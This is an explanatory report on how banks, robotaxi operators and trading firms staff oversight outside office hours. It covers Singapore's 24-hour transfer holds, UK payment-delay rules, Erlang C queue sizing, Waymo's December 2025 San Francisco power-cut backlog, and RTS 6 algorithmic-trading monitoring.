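Seven major retail banks have applied a version of this to all digital transactions since 15 October 2025, whether or not the banks suspect phishing. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) explains that a bank either rejects the transfer or holds it for 24 hours. If the customer does nothing during the hold, the bank releases the money automatically.

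If a bank blocks a transaction until the customer confirms it, the bank is requiring a form of approval. A 24-hour hold with automatic release is closer to monitoring, because the bank treats the customer's silence as consent.

The 24-hour hold is attractive at weekends because it works without bank staff, but this also means that staff may never look at the case. If the bank holds the S$12,000 transfer at 01:10 on Sunday, the hold ends at 01:10 on Monday, almost eight hours before an office-hours analyst starts work. The review is left to the customer, who at least has all of Sunday to respond.

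That depends on the customer noticing. The banks put the notice in the app or on the internet banking site, whichever the sender used for the transfer, so a thief who has taken over the account may see it before the customer does. A customer who believes the fraudster's story can see the notice and still let the hold run out.

The value of the hold therefore depends as much on how many victims cancel in time as on the accuracy of the fraud software. Suppose the average held transfer is S$30,000, 5% of them are scams, and a third of the victims cancel. Each hold then saves S$500 on average, and is worthwhile if the delay costs an honest customer less than about S$526. If only one victim in 20 cancels, the average saving falls to S$75 and the break-even cost to about S$79.

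Honest customers who can't wait have to verify the transfer at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on what their bank offers. Branches are closed at 03:00 on a Sunday. If the bank rejected the transfer instead of holding it, the customer has to verify it and then send it again.

To reduce unnecessary holds, the banks exempt recurring standing instructions and direct debits (known as GIRO payments), as well as bills from organisations they recognise. Customers can't approve other payees in advance. This is inconvenient, but it stops a thief with access to the account from approving a payee before sending the money.

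### The customer's kill switch

The framework also requires a 24-hour reporting channel and a kill switch that customers can operate themselves. DBS's *About Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)* describes the bank's kill switch, called "Safety Switch", which blocks mobile and online access to the account. The bank also has a fraud hotline.

A kill switch lets a customer who wakes at 03:00 and sees a strange transfer block access in seconds, without waiting for an analyst. Like a trading firm's kill switch, it can't reverse what has already happened. It may also prevent the customer from logging in to cancel a held transfer, so customers still need the phone line.

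Speed matters because stolen money is difficult to recover. Gan (2026), the chairman of MAS, told parliament in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* that banks try to recall funds after a report of fraud, but that scammers may already have moved them through many accounts. A customer who cancels during the hold keeps the money, while one who makes a claim afterwards may wait 21 business days for the bank to investigate, or 45 if the case is complex.

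Another safeguard needs no response from anyone. When somebody activates a digital security token on a device, the bank must block high-risk activities for at least 12 hours. DBS lists these as adding payees, raising transfer limits, turning off notifications and changing contact details. A thief who activates a token at 23:00 can't add a payee until at least 11:00 the next morning, when most customers will be awake and may have seen the alert.

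### The UK counts business days

The UK leaves more to the bank's judgement. Normally a payment has to reach the recipient's bank by the end of the business day after the order. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in force since 30 October 2024, allow a longer delay for investigation. If the sender's bank or other payment firm has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer, it can delay the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order.

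The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the customer has authorised, including those a fraudster tricked them into making. It doesn't cover card payments that the recipient initiates. The bank has to establish its grounds by the end of the next business day. By then, it normally also has to tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and anything it needs from them.

The deadlines for a payment order placed at 22:00 on Friday depend on whether the bank counts it as received that day or on Monday. The table is for a bank whose business days are Monday to Friday, in a week without public holidays.

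| | Received on Friday | Received on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Establish grounds and notify the customer by | End of Monday | End of Tuesday |
| Send or refuse the payment by | End of Thursday | End of Friday |

Even on the earlier timetable, the customer could wait just over six days. Public holidays can make the wait much longer. If a bank in England receives an order late on Thursday 24 December 2026, the fourth business day is Monday 4 January, 11 days later.

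A Treasury memorandum, available on Better Regulation, describes the extra delay as up to 72 hours. This is right for the Friday payment, whose deadline moves from the end of Monday to the end of Thursday. For an order on a Wednesday, though, the deadline moves from Thursday to the following Tuesday, which adds 120 hours.

Counting in business days suits a bank with no weekend staff. The software can pause the payment on Friday night, and an analyst has all of Monday to decide whether there are grounds for a longer delay. If nobody establishes grounds by the end of Monday, the bank can no longer extend the delay.

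A high fraud score may not be enough to justify suspicion, because the FCA expects an objective factual basis. Firms should still take the results of their fraud software into account. An unusual payment is only a reason to enquire further, because customers with regular habits sometimes make unusual payments. A payment to a new payee at 02:00 would probably count as unusual. If another bank had just reported that payee's account for fraud, the case for suspicion would be much stronger.

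The bank can use the extra time only to contact the customer, the police or others who can help it decide. It has to send the payment as soon as it establishes that it should, so it can't routinely wait until the fourth day. It is less clear whether a delay is still "necessary" if nobody works on the case all weekend. The deadlines allow for weekends, but a bank that could easily have called the customer on Saturday would find the delay harder to defend.

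The FCA also considers it likely that a bank will need a person available in real time, in a branch or on the phone, to answer the customer's questions, but it doesn't specify the hours. If the phone line is closed from Friday evening until Monday morning, a customer with a good explanation can't give it until then.

Singapore's 24-hour hold has to end in automatic release, but a UK bank that is still suspicious at the end of its delay can refuse the payment on the same terms as any other. The option to refuse protects victims who don't respond, but someone at the bank has to be there to decide.

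### Ten seconds in the EU

A euro instant transfer has to finish within ten seconds, so the software can't wait for a person and in practice must either send the money or refuse to.

This changes the threshold calculation. Let p be the chance that the transfer is fraudulent, L the loss if it is, and R the cost of refusing an honest one. Refusing is cheaper when:

p > R / (L + R)

If a fraud costs €2,000 and a wrong refusal costs €50, the software should refuse a payment when the probability of fraud is above about 2.4%. A refusal costs less if the customer has another way to pay. Banks could offer an ordinary transfer instead, which gives an analyst time to review the payment. The customer loses the speed of an instant payment but doesn't have to start over.

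In November 2025, as part of a revision of the EU's wider payment rules, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on a Payment Services Regulation. It covers monitoring, suspicious payments, liability for fraud and access to human support. How much that support helps when a payment is refused at night depends largely on when it is available, since a customer whose transfer fails at 02:00 on Saturday gains little from a right to speak to someone on Monday.

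### Who pays for a wrongful hold?

Gan told parliament that a substantial number of the transactions banks flag turn out to be legitimate, but gave no figure. Holding a legitimate transaction irritates many customers for a day, but affects others more seriously. The banks' association advises customers to plan ahead for urgent transactions, such as share purchases, so that a hold doesn't leave them with fees and charges. This is reasonable advice for planned purchases, but customers can't follow it in an emergency.

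A hold can also confuse the recipient. Some respondents told the FCA that a merchant who hasn't received the money may assume the sale has been cancelled and withhold the goods, then receive the payment days later. They were discussing open banking, where a customer pays through a third-party service that connects to the bank. The service can't cancel the payment during the delay, and the bank doesn't have to tell it what is happening.

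Customers bear much of this cost. When a UK bank uses its power to delay a payment, it has to cover any interest and charges that result directly, such as a late-payment fee on a credit card. This rule doesn't require it to compensate the customer for wider losses, such as a missed investment. Singapore's banks continue to pay interest on money they hold, but 24 hours of interest is worth very little.

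Missing a fraud can cost the bank far more. In Singapore, a bank that breaches any of its duties under the framework is expected to be the first to bear the resulting loss. In the UK, a requirement to reimburse victims of certain frauds took effect in October 2024, three weeks before the power to delay payments.

Banks therefore have a financial reason to hold too many payments. Suppose a missed fraud costs £2,000 and a wrongful hold costs £300, of which the bank pays £10, and that every hold on a fraudulent payment prevents the loss. A bank that considers only its own costs would hold any payment with more than a 0.5% chance of fraud. If it also counted the customer's costs, the threshold would be 13%. Banks also worry about losing customers, which should narrow the gap, but customers can't easily tell whether a bank is overcautious until it holds one of their payments.

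In letters to Singapore's *Straits Times* in autumn 2025, one customer objected to delays to genuine transfers, and another asked banks to exempt transfers between a customer's own accounts. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025), in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response*, replied that scammers sometimes move money between a victim's own accounts before taking it, and that a bank can't check who owns an account at another bank. They argued that some inconvenience is justified because the hold gives people time to reconsider a large transfer.

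Banks' inability to confirm ownership is a good reason not to add the exemption yet, but they could work to close that technical gap. If they did, they could at least treat such transfers as lower risk, though they would still need to watch where the money went next.

The banks' association reports that security measures at the major retail banks prevented S$78 million in scam losses in the first seven months of 2025. That total doesn't show whether the 24-hour hold is worthwhile, because it covers many measures and the seven banks' wider hold didn't start until October.

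The case for extending the hold beyond phishing is stronger. Tham reports that phishing cost victims S$13.3 million in the first half of 2024, only about 3% of the S$385.6 million lost to scams. Gan reports that in 79% of scam cases in the first half of 2025, the victims made or authorised the transfers themselves. A hold limited to stolen logins would miss most of these cases. However, Gan acknowledges that even sophisticated software has difficulty distinguishing such transfers from honest payments, so a wider hold is likely to delay more honest customers' payments.

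Better records would help show how much staffing adds to delays. The FCA expects UK firms to record the grounds for each delay, its length, the value of the payment, whether the payment eventually went through, and whether the customer was vulnerable. Completed payments are only a rough guide to false alarms, since some victims insist on paying. A bank could also record when each hold began and compare how long it holds honest payments at different times of the week. If honest payments stopped on a Tuesday morning are held for two hours and those stopped on a Friday night are held for three days, most of the difference probably comes from staffing.

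## How many people must be on duty, and how well do they decide at night?

How long a held payment waits for review depends mostly on how many people are working through the queue. The Erlang C formula, which Agner Krarup Erlang published in 1917 for planning telephone exchanges, gives the average wait when several people share a queue. Call centres use it to plan shifts, and it works equally well for a fraud desk.

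The formula needs three numbers:

- N, the number of reviewers on duty
- λ (lambda), the average number of cases that arrive in an hour
- μ (mu), the average number of cases one reviewer finishes in an hour

Dividing λ by μ gives the workload, A, which is the average number of reviewers the cases keep busy. A has to be smaller than N, or the queue grows without limit. The chance that a new case has to wait is:

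P = B / (S + B)

B = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)!

Here N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. S represents the times when at least one reviewer is free, and B the times when all of them are busy. The waits follow from P:

Mean wait = P / (Nμ − λ)

Share of cases waiting longer than t = P × e^(−(Nμ − λ) × t)

Nμ − λ is the team's spare capacity in cases per hour, t is in hours, and e is the constant 2.718.

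Suppose three reviewers each take ten minutes per case, so each finishes six an hour, and 12 cases arrive an hour. Then A is 2, B is 4, S is 5 and P is 4/9, or 44%. The spare capacity is six cases an hour, so the mean wait is 0.074 hours, about 4.4 minutes, and 27% of cases wait more than five minutes.

| Reviewers | Cases per hour | Time each reviewer is busy | Mean wait | Wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
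| 3 | 12 | 67% | 4.4 min | 27% |
| 3 | 17 | 94% | 54 min | 83% |
| 4 | 17 | 71% | 3.8 min | 25% |
| 2 | 8 | 67% | 8 min | 38% |
| 1 | 4 | 67% | 20 min | 56% |

An increase from 12 cases an hour to 17 raises the workload by 42% and makes the mean wait twelve times as long. Adding a fourth reviewer brings the mean wait back below four minutes.

The last two rows matter most at night. If a manager cuts the team from three to one because there are a third as many cases, the remaining reviewer is as busy as before, but the mean wait rises from 4.4 minutes to 20 because any case that arrives during another has to wait. To match the daytime wait, a lone reviewer would have to take fewer than two cases an hour and would be idle about 70% of the time.

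Each extra seat is expensive because covering it for the 128 hours a week outside office hours takes 3.2 people working 40 hours each, or about 3.6 if each person loses six weeks a year to leave, training and sickness. Three seats take 11 people.

### One fault, many cases

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently. In real systems, one fault can produce dozens of cases within minutes, and the formula then greatly underestimates how many people must be on duty.

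Suppose a faulty rule sends the same three reviewers 30 cases at once, on top of their usual 12 an hour. If they start on these immediately and in order, the last one waits about an hour and a half. The team has time for only six extra cases an hour, so the backlog lasts about five hours. A planner who spread those 30 cases over the whole day would enter 13.25 cases an hour into the formula and get a mean wait of seven minutes.

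The formula also assumes that reviewers take no breaks and pick up the next case at once, so it understates real waits. But the 54-minute wait is a long-run average, which overstates waits on a shift that starts with an empty queue, because they would take many hours to approach that level. A team can therefore run close to its limit on an ordinary night without noticing, until a backlog builds up that it has no spare time to clear.

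### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 23:00.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also escalates the decision by asking a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and by default it holds until the worker replies. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a large power cut, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

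Waymo (2026) later gave a timed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. The city's version is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also speaks for the police, fire and emergency management departments. Together with the mayor's text messages, which appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), they give this sequence:

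| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail, and the cars cope well |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own sites have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests rise far above normal, and remote staff take longer to answer |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo's emergency hotline about a car blocking an ambulance |
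| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the same car |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives most of its reports of obstructions |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Stopping new rides at 17:55 didn't clear the streets, because the cars already out still had to park or get back to a depot through heavy traffic.

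Unlike Tesco Bank, where an inbox went unread, Waymo had people on duty throughout. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timings support this, because five hours passed between when the first traffic signals went dark and the surge, long enough to call in staff, change the cars' instructions or withdraw some of them. Waymo then took another 55 minutes to suspend the service.

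Hotline callers also had to queue, and that queue filled up at the same time as the first. Dispatchers made 31 calls between about 15:00 and 20:00 and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Under the Erlang C formula, three people with no other duties could have answered almost 99% of the calls within 30 seconds if they had arrived at random and taken five minutes each. The real calls came in clusters, but three people would still have been a cheap improvement.

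There had also been a warning on Sunday 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text, so the normal escalation route had in practice failed.

### How bad was it?

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and in more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops for ordinary congestion. There were only 829 cars, so SFCTA, the county transportation authority, confused stops with cars when it reported after a March 2026 city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. SFCTA also reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, though Waymo notes that such retrievals include cars parked out of the way.

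The city's own count is much smaller, at 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It is probably too low, because staff in an emergency have more urgent work than filing reports about taxis. Neither count measures how long the cars blocked traffic, and Waymo declined to disclose this at the hearing.

Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. They answer requests and don't watch the cars continuously. In the extreme case where all 829 cars sent a request at once and 70 staff handled only those requests, at one minute each, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes. It might then have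 needed to send another request at the next junction.

Outsiders can't do the calculation properly because they don't know λ. All seven companies that a US senator asked in 2026 refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. That report also criticises the delay in messages between Waymo cars and staff overseas, which is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for staff in the US. The delay may matter when staff give advice about a moving hazard. During the power cut, though, the delay that mattered was the wait in the queue, and even a two-minute stop is 480 times as long as the overseas message delay.

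Staff in other time zones don't solve this problem either. Waymo has remote workers in the Philippines, where it was nine on Sunday morning when the surge began. They were presumably awake, but there weren't enough people in total.

### More staff or fewer requests

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. This would help, but few companies could keep enough people idle for an event this size. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests, in effect by raising the escalation threshold when the queue would otherwise be longest. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, and Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during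 December power outage*, quotes its product director as saying that cars there don't need to contact remote staff at traffic lights that have lost power.

This is sensible if the cars were nearly always right, as their record that Saturday suggests. It is riskier where the checks had been catching errors, so an operator should first find out how often reviewers overrule the software in such cases.

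Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. Tesco Bank needed the same kind of alert for its text messages to customers. A person who sees the total can deal with the common cause, which 70 people answering one request each may not notice. The order of the answers can matter too. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first.

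California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began drafting new rules for driverless cars in 2024, well before the power cut, and completed them in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies must answer hotline calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and direct their cars out of a closed emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet. The hotline rule has applied since 1 July 2026, at all hours when cars are on public roads, according to a legislative briefing, California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must now also report immobilised cars, which the DMV had previously learned of only from the news and social media.

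The California Public Utilities Commission did less. In August, its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state. Its staff had asked how the company protects riders during major disruptions, and found the answer responsive. San Diego's transit agency had cited the power cut and objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, but the staff replied that road safety was a matter for the DMV. Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a ruling proposed in September, deals with administrative matters such as exemptions and reinstating permits.

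A fix for one cause may not help with the next. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026 after cars stopped on flooded streets. It isn't clear whether remote staff were overloaded that time. But a flood, like a power cut, gives many cars the same problem at once, and information about which traffic lights are out doesn't help a car judge the depth of water.

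### Running an on-call rota

On-call teams usually guard against missed alerts with timed re-paging, in which the alerting system keeps calling people until somebody acknowledges. It might call the primary contact at 02:00 and again at 02:03, the secondary at 02:05 and a manager at 02:10.

If each person has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes, the chance that somebody has acknowledged is 80% by 02:05, 96% by 02:10 and 99.2% by 02:15. These figures assume that each person's failure to answer is unrelated to the others', but a phone network that fails in a power cut can make all three people unreachable, and a rota with one wrong number may well have others. A test call to everyone on the rota, at night and through the real system, checks for both problems.

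The intervals between calls should fit within the target response time. Google's target for urgent services is five minutes, so waiting five minutes before calling the secondary uses all of it. Its 30-minute target for other services leaves time to call the primary twice.

Google's *Being On-Call* recommends at least eight engineers for an on-call team at one site, or at least six at each site if there are two. With eight, a primary and a secondary can each serve for a week without anyone being on call more than one week in four. It estimates that an incident takes six hours on average, including follow-up work, so it limits each 12-hour shift to two incidents. That is far below the 12 cases an hour in the Erlang example. On-call staff suit rare and serious problems, so a bank that expects a steady stream of suspicious transfers at night needs staff working through the night.

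### Deciding after waking up

In *The effects of sleep inertia on decision-making performance* (1999), Dorothy Bruck and Damien Pisani measured how badly people decide just after an alarm wakes them. Twelve volunteers slept in a laboratory, where a fire alarm woke each of them twice in one night. After each alarm, they played ten three-minute rounds of a computer game in which they directed firefighters. In the first few minutes, their performance was as low as 51% of normal. After half an hour, it could still be 20% below normal.

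This study was small and used a game, but it suggests that people should not make irreversible decisions in the first minutes after waking. The software could ask an analyst who has just woken up to confirm a hold, which is easy to undo, and wait 20 or 30 minutes before asking whether to release or cancel the payment. If that is too slow, the organisation needs somebody who is already awake.

Evidence about people who are awake but working at night is more mixed. Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues (2020) stated their result in the title of their paper, *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments as Compared with Daytime Assignments*. Such comparisons can't entirely separate tiredness from other differences between the shifts, such as interruptions and the lack of a colleague to ask.

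Govindarajan, Urbach and colleagues (2015) found no such effect in *Outcomes of Daytime Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work*. They studied 38,978 patients in Ontario and compared operations by doctors who had treated patients after midnight with operations by the same doctors on other days. Within 30 days, 22.2% of patients had died, returned to hospital or had a complication when the doctor had worked the night before, compared with 22.4% when the doctor had not. The procedures took place in the daytime, and most of the doctors were experienced and could have postponed a case or slept for part of the night, so the study is only weak evidence that a lone analyst would decide well at 03:00.

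Tiredness may do as much harm by slowing people down as by causing errors. If the three reviewers in the first example take 12 minutes per case at night instead of ten, the mean wait rises from 4.4 to 13 minutes. If 17 cases arrived each hour, they could no longer keep up.

### Too many alerts, too much trust

People answer fewer alerts when most of them are false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a task to do while responding to alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were genuine. About 90% of the volunteers matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were genuine.

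This is a problem for the threshold formula, which set the daytime cut-off for a suspicious transfer at about a 1% chance of error. Near that cut-off, about 99 alerts in 100 are false. An analyst who behaved like the volunteers would ignore nearly all of them and miss a far larger share of errors than the 20% in the example. Fraud analysts have a duty to open every case, which should help, but they can open a case without examining it carefully. A bank may do better to set a higher threshold at night and have analysts read the few remaining cases properly.

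Reviewers can also trust the software too much, which researchers call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that flagged events. When the aid did not flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

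Professionals also follow incorrect automated suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when it was correct and less than half the time when it was wrong. If junior staff cover the night shift, as they often do, the people checking the software are the least likely to notice its mistakes.

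Neither experiment tested tired people, so how much worse the bias gets at night is uncertain. An easy precaution is to show the analyst the evidence before the software's recommendation. A bank can also slip in old cases where the software was wrong and count how many the night shift catches.

Human reviewers can also pass errors to the automated system. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo told Senator Markey's office that its cars can reject a remote worker's suggestion, but a system that escalates because it is uncertain has little basis for rejecting a bad answer. The quality of the reviewers on duty therefore limits the quality of the system's decisions at night.

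### Do attacks and faults wait for the weekend?

Some attackers choose times when offices are closed. In an August 2021 advisory, *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends*, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said they had observed an increase in high-impact ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, on holidays and weekends. Their examples came from three American holiday weekends that year and included attacks on energy and food companies. The advisory is a reason to plan for weekend attacks, but it is little help in estimating how much more likely they are, because it doesn't compare attack rates across the week.

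Faults may well follow the opposite pattern. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) estimates that about 70% of outages result from changes to a running system, and staff make most changes during working hours. A bank that stops changing its software at noon on Friday should have fewer faults over the weekend, and its staff have the afternoon to find any they have just introduced. Stopping changes does not deter thieves, who may prefer 02:00 on a Saturday because the bank's analysts are at home.

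## How fast must trading firms respond when their offices are closed?

In the EU and the UK, a trading firm's software must raise an alert within five seconds when an algorithm behaves unexpectedly, but there is no specific time limit for a person to respond. The five-second limit comes from RTS 6, a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. The UK kept the standard when it left the EU.

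RTS 6 covers algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides at least one detail of an order, such as its price, size or timing. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that the rules still apply if a trader approves every order before it goes out. It adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

### What Article 16 requires

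Most of the duties that matter out of hours are in Article 16 of the standard, *Real-time monitoring*.

| Clause | What the firm must do | When, or how fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor all its algorithmic trading | Whenever it is sending orders |
| 2 | Have both the trader and an independent risk function do the monitoring | The same hours |
| 3 | Respond to problems | "in a timely manner" |
| 4 | Let regulators and trading venues reach the monitoring staff | "at all times" |
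| 4 | Test its contact procedures, including those for out of trading hours | "periodically" |
| 5 | Generate an alert | Within five seconds of the event |
| 5 | Take remedial action after an alert | "as soon as possible" |

Under the first clause, a firm that sends orders at 03:00 has to monitor them at 03:00. This includes orders from clients who trade under the firm's code, so a bank whose own traders leave at 18:00 may still have to monitor a client's algorithm until midnight. A firm can end the duty by sending no more orders, but earlier orders may stay in the market and trade. The clause doesn't clearly cover those, so a careful firm would cancel them or keep monitoring them.

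The second clause makes night trading expensive because firms need two monitors. One is the trader in charge of the algorithm. The other must be able to challenge the trader and must not report to them. ESMA says that the head of the trading desk doesn't count as independent, and that an IT team lacks the powers to challenge a trader. The second monitor can work for an outside company, which may help small firms that can't staff a night shift.

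The cost of monitoring will matter more if London trades overnight. UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6* reports that the London Stock Exchange plans a venue called LSE 24, open on weekdays from 18:00 to 08:50 Central European Time. A firm that traded there for all five sessions would need two people monitoring for about 74 hours a week. That would take 3.7 people working 40 hours each, or just over four once leave, training and sickness are included.

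Those monitors probably can't be on call. The standard doesn't specify where they must be, but a person asleep at home isn't monitoring anything in real time. An on-call rota can still provide expertise and authority at night.

The fourth clause applies even when the firm isn't trading. If an exchange has a question on Saturday afternoon about Friday's orders, it must be able to reach the monitoring staff. Tests of contact procedures must also check that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time during an emergency. Such a test would have found the wrong telephone number on Tesco Bank's weekend rota.

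### Five seconds for the alert

Suppose a faulty algorithm buys £20,000 of shares every second, and the firm loses 2% of their value when it sells them again. Here is how the cost depends on when somebody stops it:

| Time the algorithm is stopped | Shares bought | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the alert, after 5 seconds | £100,000 | £2,000 |
| 1 minute after the alert | £1.3 million | £26,000 |
| 20 minutes after the alert | £24.1 million | £482,000 |

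The response time in the first row is realistic only if software stops the algorithm. A trader at a screen might manage the second, and the third is plausible for someone on call who has to wake up and log in. Cutting the alert time from five seconds to one would save £1,600 in each case, which makes little difference if the person takes 20 minutes to respond.

"As soon as possible" is vague, but it makes more sense to apply it to a firm's staffing decisions as well as to how quickly the staff on duty respond. Otherwise, a firm with poor night cover would have an easier duty than one with good cover, which is probably not what anyone intended.

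Each firm can work out how fast it must respond. It is reasonable not to set one number for all firms, because a firm that sends thousands of orders a second may need to act within seconds, while one that spreads a single purchase over a day may have several minutes. If the firm in the example can bear a loss of £50,000, it has to stop the algorithm within 125 seconds, which leaves two minutes after the alert. Even a five-minute on-call target is too slow, so the firm needs someone awake or a hard block that stops the algorithm once it has bought £2.5 million of shares.

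### Using the kill switch at night

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires trading firms to have a kill switch. The requirement concerns what a firm is able to do, so a firm could have a working switch and still take an hour to use it. The obvious remedy is to let the night monitor use it without asking permission.

ESMA describes several milder responses to an alert. The firm can cancel particular orders, stop an algorithm in one share, on one market or for one client, stop the algorithm altogether, or withdraw from the market. Narrower responses disrupt normal business less but require a better understanding of the fault, which a person monitoring alone at 03:00 may not have. A sensible night procedure would therefore start with a broad stop and let the day staff restart trading selectively.

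ESMA expects a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent or help. Otherwise the firm's response time at night would depend on the supplier's opening hours.

### Is RTS 6 still in force in the UK?

The UK has been moving EU-derived financial rules into its regulators' rulebooks, including the MiFID Organisational Regulation in October 2025. Katten's *UK Regulators Transfer MiFID Organisational Regulation into Domestic Rulebooks* reports that a separate instrument made technical amendments to the governance of algorithmic trading at the same time.

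RTS 6 is still in force in the same regulation. National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions* describes an autumn 2026 proposal to remove some record-keeping details from that regulation, as part of new transaction reporting rules due in April 2028. The Financial Conduct Authority would have little reason to amend a regulation that was no longer in force.

### What UK and EU supervisors have found

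The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. At many, an order that failed a check couldn't leave the firm's system.

The weaknesses were mostly about who was responsible for what. Some firms hadn't clearly defined or recorded who owned their controls, and some lists of algorithms didn't name the people approved to operate them. A colleague probably knows who to ask during the day, but someone monitoring an algorithm at night needs a name and a telephone number if it malfunctions. A gap in the list could add minutes to the response.

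The FCA also found that some firms had few people to investigate many alerts about possible market abuse, such as price manipulation. Staff usually investigate these alerts after the trade, so a delay is less dangerous than with a runaway algorithm. Still, the finding suggests that some firms generate more alerts than they can handle even during the day.

The review relied mainly on the firms' own assessments, along with data requests and meetings, and didn't report on night cover. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, the regulator asked two firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that they will meet the requirements.

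ESMA and national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had controls, but their quality varied. ESMA's briefing, which followed the review, isn't binding, but *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

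ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. A trader can't override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit behind it. Any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance teams. If those teams work office hours, an order that hits a hard block at 22:00 will stay blocked until morning. This is usually the right default for a new purchase, but it could be costly if the order would have reduced a risky position. A firm that trades at night should decide in advance who can review a limit then.

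For soft blocks, ESMA suggests requiring the trader to take an active step to continue, such as re-entering the order's details. That is harder to click through than the warnings at Citigroup, although a trader could still type the same wrong number twice. ESMA also wants monitoring staff to see soft blocks and receive an alert when several occur together, which gives them a chance to notice a pattern in warnings the trader has dismissed one at a time.

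### AI that produces trading signals

Some firms now use AI to generate trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human involvement. ESMA asks firms to account for this when they set pre-trade limits. A signal can be wrong even when the algorithm that acts on it works correctly, so testing the algorithm alone may miss the error.

AI models also change over time. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A night monitor who learned how a strategy behaved in January may not recognise its normal behaviour in June, and so may stop harmless trading or allow harmful trading to continue.

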